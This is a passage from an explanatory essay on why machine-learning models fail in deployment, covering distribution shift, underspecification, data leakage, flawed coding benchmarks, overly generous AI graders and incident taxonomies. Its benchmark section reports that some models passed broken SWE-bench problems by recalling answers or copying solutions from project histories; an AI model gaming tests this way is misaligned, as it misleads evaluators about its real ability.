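Raising the threshold removes nearly all the false matches in both groups. The ratio between the groups worsens, from 17 to about 43, but so few errors remain that a small test might miss the difference and lead a developer to report no statistically significant bias. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, a research centre at Cambridge, describes such a result for the separate, live system used by London's Metropolitan Police. The National Physical Laboratory found very few false positives and no significant difference between groups at thresholds of 0.6 or above. That is reassuring about the number of people wrongly stopped at those settings, but it doesn't prove that the software recognises all faces equally well.

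A higher threshold also loses some true matches, and police have an incentive to keep it low. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The data regulator, the ICO, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointed nobody had told it of the bias earlier. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement with no statistically significant bias and would test it in early 2026.

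A false match leads to a wrongful arrest only when people act on it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to false matches as of March 2026, mostly of Black people. It describes how people use the software as a key part of the problem. In one of the cases, police had searched with a grainy photograph.

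### Times: a pandemic and a housing market

A model can also go out of date in the same place where it is already used. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that the original Epic model flagged 9% of patients a day three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case and 21% three weeks after it.

Part of the rise in the alert rate came from a fall in the number of patients, from 10,159 to 6,634, after hospitals cancelled planned operations and so had fewer of the healthier patients. If only patients who didn't trigger alerts had left, and nothing else had changed, the same 953 alerts a day would have come from 14% of patients. But alerts also rose to 1,363 a day, so roughly half of the increase in the rate must have come from new or sicker patients. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after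 nurses complained that there were too many.

The researchers didn't measure whether the alerts were accurate, and an alert for a patient with severe COVID-19 might well have been correct. But they point out that hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections, so even a correct alert could lead staff to respond incorrectly.

Zillow, an American property website, is the usual business example. It bought houses directly from their owners and resold them. In November 2021 it announced that it would stop, after writing down the value of its houses by $304 million in one quarter. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices.

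The forecasts were clearly part of the problem. They had to stay accurate for the months between buying a house and selling it, in a market that the pandemic had disrupted. But managers decide how many houses to buy and how much room to leave for error. A company that had bought fewer houses at lower offers could have survived the same forecasts, so the size of the loss doesn't measure how bad the model was.

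Any company that buys at a model's valuations also has a problem that past sales won't reveal. Imagine a model that values half of all houses 5% too high and half 5% too low, so that its errors average zero. Owners often know their houses better than the model does. If 80% of them accept an offer that is too high and 20% accept one that is too low, the company overpays on average by

$$0.8 \times 5\% - 0.2 \times 5\% = 3\%.$$

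That is \$12,000 on a \$400,000 house. The company ends up owning a biased selection of houses even though the market hasn't moved and the model has no bias across all houses.

### Can a developer predict the drop?

A developer rarely has many labelled examples from the new place, but often has plenty of unlabelled ones, such as scans without a diagnosis. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what these can reveal. Their theorem covers models that answer yes or no. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the family of models that the developer could have picked, and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ the error rates of a model $h$ on the source and the target. Then for every model in the family,

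$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(p_S, p_T) + \lambda.$$

A model's error in the new place is at most its error in the old one, plus one term for how much the inputs differ between the two places and another for how well any single model could do in both.

The middle term, half of $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$, is the largest difference, for any two models in the family, between how often they disagree on the source and how often they disagree on the target. It ignores changes in the data that can't affect any model in the family, such as a change in colour when all the models work in black and white. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of source error and target error for any single model in the family.

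Suppose the speech recogniser from the first section only has to tell "yes" from "no". As before, it gets 5% of the developer's clips wrong, 10% of which come from cars, and 20% of the users' clips, 60% of which do. If two models agree on every quiet clip and disagree on every car clip, their rate of disagreement rises from 10% to 60%, which makes the middle term 50 points. Let the best single model get 1% of the developer's clips and 2% of the users' clips wrong, so that $\lambda$ is 3 points. The theorem then guarantees an error of at most

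$$5\% + 50\% + 3\% = 58\%.$$

This guarantee is correct, since the actual error is 20%, but it allows a higher error than tossing a coin would give. It gets weaker still when the developer has to estimate the middle term from samples, because the full theorem adds a margin that grows with the flexibility of the family. For a very simple family, with a *VC dimension* (the standard measure of flexibility) of 10, the margin would be about 20 percentage points at 95% confidence, even with 100,000 unlabelled clips from each source. For a large neural network, it would normally exceed 100 points.

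The bound gives some reason for optimism when the inputs are similar and one model can do well in both places. But a large bound doesn't mean the model will fail. Developers can estimate a divergence closely related to the one in the bound by training a classifier to guess which source an example came from. A network could do this almost perfectly for the chest X-rays from two hospital systems described earlier. When inputs are that far apart, the middle term is close to 100 points and the bound is useless, yet a model may still work well enough on both sources.

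Unlabelled examples also can't show that a model is safe to move, because calculating $\lambda$ requires right answers from the new place. If Detroit and New York had identical houses, the middle term would be zero for a model predicting whether a house would sell for more than \$500,000. But if the answer differed between the cities for half of the houses, any single model's error rates in the two cities would add up to at least 50%. Ben-David and colleagues expected such differences to be small in many applications, such as moving a spam filter to a new user, because people generally agree about what spam is.

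Because theory guarantees so little, researchers have measured how models perform in settings they weren't trained on. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled a benchmark from shifts that occur in practice, including wildlife-camera photographs, satellite images and tissue slides. In the wildlife task, a model has to name the animals in photographs taken at locations that were not in its training data.

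*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on familiar and shifted data, including wildlife and satellite images from WILDS. Models that did better on familiar data nearly always did better on shifted data too. The relationship held across model designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training, and it was tighter than expected from existing theory.

This helps a developer choose between models, but it doesn't mean the models keep their accuracy. Suppose three models score 80%, 85% and 90% on familiar pictures, and 60%, 67.5% and 75% on pictures from new places. The correlation is perfect, but even the best model loses 15 points. A developer who knows only the familiar scores can pick the best model but can't tell whether it's accurate enough to use in new places.

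The correlation was weaker for some kinds of artificial damage to images and for the tissue slides. The tissue-slide exception matters because the slides come from different hospitals, and choosing the wrong model could do the most harm in medicine. The chest X-ray experiment didn't fit the pattern either, since a stronger link between hospital and disease raised the score only on images from hospitals in the training data.

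Large pretrained models may narrow the gap. A model could do well on pictures from a new wildlife camera because it has learned what animals look like in any setting, or because its pretraining data already contained pictures from that area. In the second case, it may still fail in the next new area. When a model has been trained on much of the web, outsiders often can't tell which explanation is right.

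The very large image model described earlier, which relied mostly on shape, suggests that scale helps models learn features that carry over, at least for ordinary photographs. Hospital records and scans are harder to collect in such quantities, and hospitals record the same illness in different ways. It is still unclear whether pretraining can close the gap for medical data. The best recent results for sepsis came from models that hospitals had tuned or trained on their own patients.

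### When a system changes its own data

So far the world has changed and the model has stayed the same. A model in use can also change the cases it later meets, because people act on its output. In the usual formula for the error rate, the distribution $p$ has nothing to do with the model. Here it depends on the model $f$ that people are using:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_f}\,[\ell(f(x), y)].$$

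Replacing the model therefore changes the data as well as the predictions, so records collected under the old model may be a poor guide to how the new one will perform.

When a model's warnings lead to better care, the resulting records can make those warnings look wrong. Suppose a certain group of patients has a 30% risk of dying under normal care, and a hospital halves that to 15% by giving extra care to everyone the model flags. The new records show a 15% death rate. If the hospital retrains the model on them, it may stop flagging these patients, who would then lose the extra care and return to a 30% risk. The rule about asthma and pneumonia came from the same kind of pattern, but in that case doctors had created the pattern without a model's help.

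The effect can also make a model look better than it is. In 2026, Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if doctors had ordered a culture, such as a blood test for bacteria, and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both. If 200 of 1,000 flagged patients would have met the definition anyway, and the alerts cause another 50 to meet it, the model's precision rises from 20% to 25% even though its predictions are no better. Some of the 50 may have had sepsis that doctors would otherwise have missed, but it's impossible to tell which from the records.

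Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. They think the effect was probably limited, because sepsis rates at the four health systems stayed about the same after the new model arrived and staff had already been getting alerts from the old one. The Massachusetts study supports their view, because Dutta and colleagues hid the scores from clinicians, so no alert could have influenced an order. Using the same definition of sepsis, the AUC there was 0.89, within the range of 0.82 to 0.92 at the four health systems.

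Hiding the scores gives cleaner data, but it's much easier before a hospital starts using a model. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, side by side, but the hospitals already relied on the alerts to care for patients.

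## Why do tests miss these failures, and how can one tell which is at work?

A developer usually makes a held-out test by setting aside a random part of the data, so the test has the same faults as the rest, whether those are sheep that nearly all stand on grass, young goats labelled as sheep, or a shortage of clips from cars. The test therefore gives a fair estimate of the error rate on data from that source but can't reveal what is wrong with the source.

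### Many models with the same score

Even sound data can leave a model's behaviour undecided. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. Infected people pass the disease on at a rate $\beta$ per day and stay infectious for $D$ days. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate

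$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}.$$

Early case counts determine only the difference $\beta - 1/D$. Setting $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ gives the same growth, 0.2 per day, as setting $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$, so both fit the early counts perfectly. But 30% of the population is ill at the peak if infections last ten days, compared with only 4.5% if they last two.

In machine learning, the same situation is called *underspecification*: many models pass the same held-out test equally well but behave differently in deployment. To look for it, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image network ResNet-50 on the same photographs, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's starting values and other random choices in training. They then tested all the copies on ordinary photographs, photographs with severe artificial damage, and ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual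 positions and settings.

| Test photographs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |
| Too bright | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Low contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |

The copies' scores differed about 24 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary photographs didn't predict how well it would do on pixelated ones. Still, every copy did badly on the pixelated ones. The average score fell by 56 points, far more than the differences between copies, so underspecification explains only a small part of that failure.

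Medical models showed the same pattern. Ten copies of a model for diabetic eye disease varied more on photographs from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. Fifteen versions of a model that predicts kidney injury had nearly equal held-out scores, but the scores fell and varied more when D'Amour and colleagues shifted the patients' records to another time of day and removed some blood tests. Some versions had relied heavily on when and how staff ordered tests, which can differ between hospitals. A model trained without the time of day did equally well on the held-out test, so this reliance was unnecessary.

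Language models also vary from one training run to the next. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model given the same extra training had a harmfulness score between 0.73 and 0.82, depending on the random seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation from retraining was about twice the sampling error of a 1,000-question test, which was 3.4 percentage points either way. A developer who compares two methods by training once with each can easily mistake a lucky seed for a better method.

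This is consistent with *Accuracy on the Line*, which found that models with higher scores on familiar data nearly always did better on shifted data. That study compared models whose scores differed widely, whereas the scores of copies that all get 75.9% differ too little to predict which will do better on shifted data.

Retraining with new random seeds also helps to identify a shortcut. If every copy makes the same mistake, the shortcut behind it probably improves accuracy on the training data, as when surgeons' ink indicates which lesions doctors found suspicious. If only some copies make it, the data didn't determine which behavior the model would learn, and a developer may be able to rule out the bad copies without losing held-out accuracy. Agreement between copies is weaker evidence than disagreement, because a shared mistake could also come from their common design or training procedure.

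### Data leakage

A held-out score can also overstate how well a model will perform even on new data from the same source. *Data leakage* occurs when the training or test data contain information that would not be available in real use and that inflates the score. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, describe a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs to treat it. Another study put different images of the same patients in both the training and test sets.

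Suppose 60% of the scans in a test belong to patients who also appear in training. A model that recognises those patients gets 95% of their scans right, but it gets only 70% right for new patients. Its score is

$$0.6 \times 95\% + 0.4 \times 70\% = 85\%,$$

and a hospital that uses it on new patients will get 70%.

Leakage can also happen before the split. In the earlier example of 10 skin photographs and 1,000 useless features, one feature matched all 10 labels by luck. A developer who picks that feature and then holds back three photographs for testing will get a perfect test score, because they also used those three to choose the feature.

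Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews that had found leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. One review in law found problems in 156 of 171 papers. The list includes only errors that someone looked for and found, so it can't show what share of all papers are affected. It also defines leakage broadly, including test sets from the wrong place or population, which elsewhere in this field would count as distribution shift.

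Kapoor and Narayanan redid four studies of civil war to see how much leakage can matter. Each study had reported that complex models predicted wars much better than logistic regression, a simple, decades-old statistical method. In three of them, the original researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, or had reused data prepared that way. The fourth used stand-ins for the outcome as inputs. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no substantively better than logistic regression.

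### Tests with wrong answers

SWE-bench Verified, the collection of programming problems that METR used, had both leakage and faulty marking. A model gets a description of a bug and has to repair the code so that it passes automatic tests the model can't see.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, which OpenAI chose because its model o3 didn't solve them consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

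- In 35.5%, the tests were too strict. One set required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for work that nobody had asked for. One description covered a single fault, but the tests came from a repair that had fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had various other flaws.

The audited problems were the ones a strong model found hard, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole collection. That 59.4% is 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. A programmer who solved everything except those 82 would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

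But models could sometimes pass the flawed problems by remembering the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its written reasoning drew on release notes for the finished software. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory. Because strict tests lowered scores and remembered answers raised them, nobody could work out a model's real ability from its total score.

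OpenAI recommended another collection, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an AI-assisted review flagged 27.4% of the 731 public problems as broken, and engineers flagged 34.1%. OpenAI estimated the share at about 30%. Besides the kinds of faults it had found in the older collection, OpenAI found misleading descriptions and tests so lenient that an incomplete repair could pass.

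The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the problems are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones could score at most 70%, so the top model must have passed broken problems making up at least 10% of the collection. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories.

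OpenAI did both audits itself, and it has an obvious interest in blaming its models' failures on the tests. But it had also put together SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, so both audits exposed its own mistakes. An outsider's audit, described in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% of the problems were unsolvable. This roughly agrees with OpenAI's figures, which come to about 23–25% after excluding problems whose main fault was a lenient test, since those are solvable.

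### Graders that are too generous

Freelance work has no automatic tests, and paying people to judge it is expensive. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety built an AI agent that opens the finished files and judges whether a client would accept them. The Center adjusted the agent until its overall acceptance rate for work by four earlier models matched that of human evaluators, then tried it on work by two new models.

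| Work by | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | About 3% | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

A fairly small error rate can greatly inflate the score when most of the work is bad. If the judge accepted everything that people accepted, it needed to let through only about 12% of GPT-5.5's unacceptable projects to nearly triple the score. It can't have let through more than about 3% of the earlier models' unacceptable projects. The newer models' failures probably looked better. For example, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. The judge would have had to open and inspect the 3D file to notice, and today's agents are poor at using 3D software.

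The judge still put both new models above the old ones and ranked the models almost as people did (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect). It was much worse at measuring the gaps between models. People accepted a third more of Opus 4.8's projects than of GPT-5.5's, while the judge accepted only 5% more. A developer could use such a judge to look for signs of progress, but not to decide whether a system is ready to work for clients.

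### Too few trials

A perfect score on a small test allows a surprisingly high failure rate. If a system fails with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of seeing no failure at all is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

If each trial fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials falls to about 5% when $pn = \ln 20 \approx 3$. After $n$ trials without a failure, we can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. With a hundred trials, that limit is about 3%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one of them fails.

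At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a service that handles a million requests a day would fail 100 times daily. The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, so 30,000 pictures of the same 20 car designs would show very little about how a system performs on other cars.

### Averages that hide a group

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, imagine a model that predicts which patients will have to return to hospital. It is right for 85% of patients at one hospital and 83% at another, a difference that few managers would worry about. But suppose 10% of the patients have kidney disease, and the model is still right for 85% of everyone else. Its accuracy on the kidney patients must then be 65%, because

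$$0.9 \times 85\% + 0.1 \times 65\% = 83\%.$$

The kidney patients have lost 20 points of accuracy, and the average has lost two.

Scoring each group separately helps, but small groups give noisy scores. A test of 500 patients would include only about 50 with kidney disease, and the margin of error on their 65% score would be 13 points either way. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant when nothing is wrong.

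Singh and colleagues deal with this by having an expert decide in advance the smallest group and the smallest drop that matter. Their method then tests whether any group of at least that size has had a larger drop. If so, it tests which variables could explain the drop, such as a change in how a hospital records a disease. The method needs less data than one that has to identify every affected patient.

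### Finding the cause

The identity from the first section splits a system's failure rate on the job, $D$, into training error ($A$), the increase on new cases from the same source ($B - A$), the further increase on field cases ($C - B$), and the increase from counting unfinished jobs rather than incorrect outputs ($D - C$). A developer can measure these terms and then use further checks to narrow down the cause.

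| Check | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Inspect the test and its marking | Leakage, wrong answers, a generous grader |
| Compare training error with experts' error | A task too broad or hard for the model |
| Plot the learning curve | Whether more of the same data would help |
| Label a random sample from the field | The size of $C - B$ |
| Score subgroups | Where the errors are concentrated |
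| Train a classifier to tell training cases from field cases | Whether the inputs differ, and how |
| Remove or alter a suspect feature | Whether the model relies on it |
| Retrain with new seeds | Whether the data force the mistake |
| Follow cases to the end of the job | The size of $D - C$ |

The classifier can do more than detect a difference. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, use it to split $C - B$ into three parts. Let $g(x)$ be the probability the classifier gives that case $x$ came from the field, after training on equal numbers from each source. The developer weights each held-out case from the old source by $g(x)$ and each field case by $1 - g(x)$. Cases that clearly belong to one source then count for little, and the two weighted sets contain roughly the same mix of cases. If $B_s$ and $C_s$ are the error rates on these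 shared cases, then

$$C - B = (B_s - B) + (C_s - B_s) + (C - C_s).$$

In an example from Cai and colleagues, a model trained to predict employment in West Virginia is right 70% of the time there but 61% of the time in Maryland. If $B_s - B$ is large, Maryland has more of the people whose employment was already hard to predict in West Virginia. If $C_s - B_s$ is large, similar people have different chances of having a job in the two states. If $C - C_s$ is large, the model does badly on kinds of people who were rare or absent in West Virginia.

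### An invented clinic

Suppose a group of clinics uses a model to sort appointment requests into urgent and routine. The developer trained it on 20,000 notes that nurses at one hospital wrote during phone calls, and reported a held-out error of 4%. Some patients turn out to be in both the training and test sets. Once the developer removes them from the test set, $B$ is 5%.

Training error, $A$, is 3%. Two doctors who sort the same notes disagree about as often, so this error has little room to fall. Held-out error is 6.6% after training on 5,000 notes, 5.7% after 10,000 and 5% after 20,000. If this trend continues, another 20,000 notes from the hospital would lower held-out error by about 0.6 percentage points.

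Doctors then label 1,000 random requests from the clinics. They include requests that the model called routine, because an urgent case filed as routine may raise no alarm. The model gets 170 wrong, so $C$ is 17%. Staff also check what happened to each patient and find that 210 got the wrong appointment or none, so $D$ is 21%. Altogether,

$$21\% = 3 + 2 + 12 + 4 \text{ points}.$$

The 4 points include correctly sorted requests that nobody read until the next day. The 12 points matter most, and the subgroup scores show where they come from. The model missorted 30 of the 600 requests that nurses took by phone (5%) and 140 of the 400 that patients typed into a website (35%).

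A classifier can't distinguish the clinics' phone notes from the hospital's, but it identifies the web requests nearly every time. The shared cases are therefore the phone notes, on which the model has a 5% error rate at both the hospital and the clinics. $B_s - B$ and $C_s - B_s$ are both zero, so $C - C_s$, the part for unfamiliar cases, accounts for all 12 points.

The classifier relies mostly on whether a request includes a temperature. The hospital's nurses had asked for one mainly when they were worried, and website users aren't asked for one. To test whether this matters, the developer takes 200 urgent phone notes that the model sorted correctly and deletes the normal temperatures from them. Doctors agree that every case is still urgent, but the model now classifies 70 of them as routine, which shows that it has learned a shortcut. Five copies trained with new seeds all make the same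 mistake, which suggests that the shortcut comes from patterns in the hospital's notes.

The developer retrains the model without temperatures. Errors on web requests fall from 35% to 13%, and errors on phone notes rise from 5% to 5.5%, so $C$ falls from 17% to 8.5%. The held-out error also rises to 5.5%, so a developer who looked only at the held-out test would have kept the worse model.

### Two causes with the same symptoms

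The model's error rate is still more than twice as high on web requests as on phone notes. One possible reason is that patients use phrases the model hasn't learned, such as "tight across the front" where a nurse would write "chest pain". Another is that the same words mean something different on the website. A nurse writes "chest pain" after asking a few questions to rule out heartburn, but a patient with heartburn may type it too.

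Both causes would produce the same $A$, $B$ and $C$, the same bad subgroup and the same result from the classifier. Cai and colleagues' method can't separate them either, because it compares the right answers only for cases that both sources produce, and the hospital has no web requests.

A nurse could rewrite 200 of the web requests in the hospital's style without adding any facts. If the model then made far fewer errors, the wording would be the more likely cause, and if it made as many as before, the missing questions would be more likely. The experiment is imperfect because an experienced nurse may reveal her own opinion in her wording. But the developer can start collecting labelled web requests without waiting for the result, because a model needs them to learn either the patients' phrases or how often "chest pain" on the website turns out to be urgent.

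## Do recorded incidents fit these categories?

The developer of the clinics' model could retrain it, alter its inputs and find out what happened to each patient, but people who study a failure from outside usually have only press reports and court papers. Even so, researchers have sorted hundreds of recorded incidents by cause. Many of the causes match the four kinds of failure (a task that is too broad, thin data, misleading data or inputs, and training that was simpler than real use or unlike it), but others have little to do with learning from examples.

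### A taxonomy from 283 cases

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argue that many AI products on the market don't work, and that critics assume otherwise almost as often as sellers do. They started from AIAAIC, a public list of over 800 AI incidents and controversies, and kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the product was claimed to use AI or data and the technology's own failure caused the harm. They then tagged each case by what went wrong and merged the tags into four classes.

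| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | No model could do the job | Software that claims to predict criminality from a person's face |
| Engineering failures | Poor design, careless work or missing safeguards | A smoke alarm that people could switch off by accident, because it took a wave of the hand as a command |
| Failures after deployment | New conditions, attacks or unplanned uses | A Google search for what to do during a seizure that returned a list of things not to do |
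| Failures of communication | False or misleading claims | ScaleFactor, a start-up whose accounting "AI" was mostly human accountants |

The third class overlaps most with the four-part list, since it includes distribution shift and confusing inputs. But the same failure can fall under different categories on the two lists. IBM trained a cancer-advice system on invented patients, and it gave unsafe recommendations. On the four-part list, this is simplified training, but Raji and colleagues count it as an impossible task because American medical records were too fragmented and full of errors to supply what the system needed. Both can be right, since developers are more likely to invent patients when real records are unusable.

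### Tasks that no data could solve

The four categories don't include impossible tasks. Raji and colleagues' main example is software that predicts where crimes will happen. It needs to learn from accurate crime records, which don't exist because victims don't report every crime and police find more crime where they look for it.

Suppose two districts each have 100 burglaries a year, and the police record 60 in one and 30 in the other. A model could predict both recorded figures perfectly and still wrongly estimate that the first district has twice as many burglaries. If the developer scored it against police records, its $A$, $B$ and $C$, defined earlier, would all be zero, and the whole error would be in $D - C$. Training it on ten more years of records like these wouldn't fix the error. Narrowing the task to a single street wouldn't either, because the records for that street also leave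 out burglaries.

Raji and colleagues accept, however, that arguments for calling a task impossible can rest on contested philosophical or moral grounds, and that one developer may be able to do what another can't. For example, a country with complete, well-kept medical records might manage the task IBM failed at.

### What sellers claim

In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's face-recognition service at its default setting. The service falsely matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon replied that police should use a confidence threshold of 95% or 99%, but Raji and colleagues found that the company had promoted the service with thresholds of 80% or 85%. At least one police customer said it hadn't known it needed to change the setting.

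Retraining the model would not fix this, because part of the failure is what the seller told its customers. An easy test can also lead to a false claim. In 2018, Microsoft announced that its Chinese-to-English translation was as accurate as a human's. Outside researchers compared it with expert translators or let the judges see the surrounding sentences, and found that it wasn't. Simplified testing explains Microsoft's result, but it doesn't cover the harm to a customer who believed the announcement.

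### How outsiders infer a cause

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, also tries to label the technical causes of incidents. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, describe its method, called Goals, Methods and Failures:

1. The annotator reads the reports to find the system's purpose, which they nearly always reveal.
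2. The annotator looks up earlier incidents involving systems with the same purpose, and uses these and general technical knowledge to work out how the developers probably built this one.
3. From the purpose, the probable design and the earlier incidents, the annotator infers the likely causes.

Each label is either "known", meaning nearly certain, or "potential", meaning likely. The annotator can attach supporting passages and explain the reasoning.

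The first 41 incidents averaged 1.20 labels for goals, 2.43 for methods and 3.78 for technical causes, or about 304 labels in total. Of these, 51% were only potential, meaning they were informed guesses. If none of the guesses were for goals, about 61% of the labels for methods and causes were guesses. An annotator who consults earlier labels may also copy a wrong one.

The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page gave these as the most common causes in July 2026:

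| Marked "known" | Incidents | Marked "potential" | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation failure | 68 | Limited dataset | 26 |
| Unsafe exposure or access | 47 | Distributional bias | 25 |
| Lack of transparency | 42 | Generalisation failure | 24 |
| Distributional bias | 39 | Incomplete data attribute capture | 20 |
| Misinformation generation hazard | 36 | Underfitting | 15 |

The top known cause, poor generalisation, fits the fourfold list but doesn't identify a single category, since thin data, a shortcut or distribution shift could each produce it. The next two, unsafe access and lack of transparency, fall outside the list. "Limited dataset", the label closest to thin data, is the most common potential cause but isn't among the top five known ones. This doesn't show that thin data is rare, because outsiders who can see that a car hit something can seldom see what was in its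 training data.

Most incidents have no such labels. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that annotators had applied them to 188 of more than 750 incidents. By March 2026 the database held 1,366 incidents, and contributors had filled in the optional labels inconsistently, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026). The labelled incidents also lean toward older kinds of system, with 37 about autonomous driving and 18 about chatbots.

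### Causes usually combine

An average of 3.78 causes per incident suggests that failures rarely have just one. The average is partly inflated because labels such as "distributional bias" and "generalisation failure" can describe the same fault. But the Uber crash in Tempe had several distinct causes, including the software's treatment of jaywalkers and an inattentive operator. Raji and colleagues reasonably list it under missing safety features, but a tally with only one cause per incident would omit the others.

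A tally that allows several causes per incident also makes it hard to estimate how many incidents a fix would prevent. If distribution shift contributed to 40% of incidents, eliminating it might prevent far fewer than 40%, because the other causes would still have produced some of them. In other cases, removing one of several causes would have prevented the incident. For example, an attentive operator would probably have prevented the Tempe crash.

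### Failures of language-model systems

Newer taxonomies put more weight on how people use AI. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, examined 499 incidents involving systems that produce text, images, audio or video. They started with Raji and colleagues' taxonomy but had to add causes related to use, and ended up with 14 kinds of failure. Most incidents came from problems with use, including deliberate misuse, and most harmed people who hadn't used the system.

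Li and colleagues recorded the immediate causes of harm. If a chatbot invents a court case, "hallucination" is such a cause, but it doesn't explain why the model hallucinated. The model may have seen too few examples or learned from scoring that rewards guesses. The fourfold list covers these earlier causes, so both classifications can correctly describe the same incident.

Deliberate harm also makes up a growing share of recorded incidents. MIT's *Incident Overview*, which uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database, attributes about half of all incidents to intentional acts. MIT's *Incident Timeline* shows that the share attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose. The number of capability failures could still have risen, though. An increase from 50 out of 100 incidents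 to 60 out of 300, for example, would reduce their share from 50% to 20%.

The counts aren't stable. In March 2025 the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page listed 270 incidents under system failures and 157 under malicious actors. By July 2026 the database listed 261 system failures and 283 incidents under malicious actors. A running total of past incidents can't fall unless someone relabels or removes entries, so this must have happened to some of the system failures.

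Other causes arise in the software around a model. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists 15 ways that applications built on language models fail. For example, an outside tool may change its data format, or a company may send requests to a weaker model to save money. A well-trained model can't prevent either. Vinay drew the list from published research, not from a collection of incidents, so it doesn't show how common each failure is.

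### Are half of all failures silent?

In 2023 a New York lawyer filed a brief that cited six court cases ChatGPT had invented. The citations looked real, and the lawyer's own review did not reveal that they were fake. This is a *silent failure*, one that triggers no alert when it happens. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) reports that 53% of public incidents were silent, meaning that they came to light only through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint.

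The abstract describes all 50 incidents as real, but 14 are composites that Bajaj assembled from anonymised patterns. The 53% is 19 of the other 36. Even if those 36 were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points either way. They came from court documents, regulators' filings, company reports, academic papers and the press. One is the British Post Office's Horizon scandal, which involved accounting software from 1999, not a language model. Five of the 19 are failures of the tests or monitoring themselves, which Bajaj's taxonomy treats as silent by definition. Without those five, the share is 14 of 31, or 45%.

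Bajaj labelled the incidents alone. A second engineer later sorted 20 of them into the taxonomy's classes and agreed with Bajaj every time. But the engineer worked only from the class definitions, so the agreement doesn't test whether the incidents were silent.

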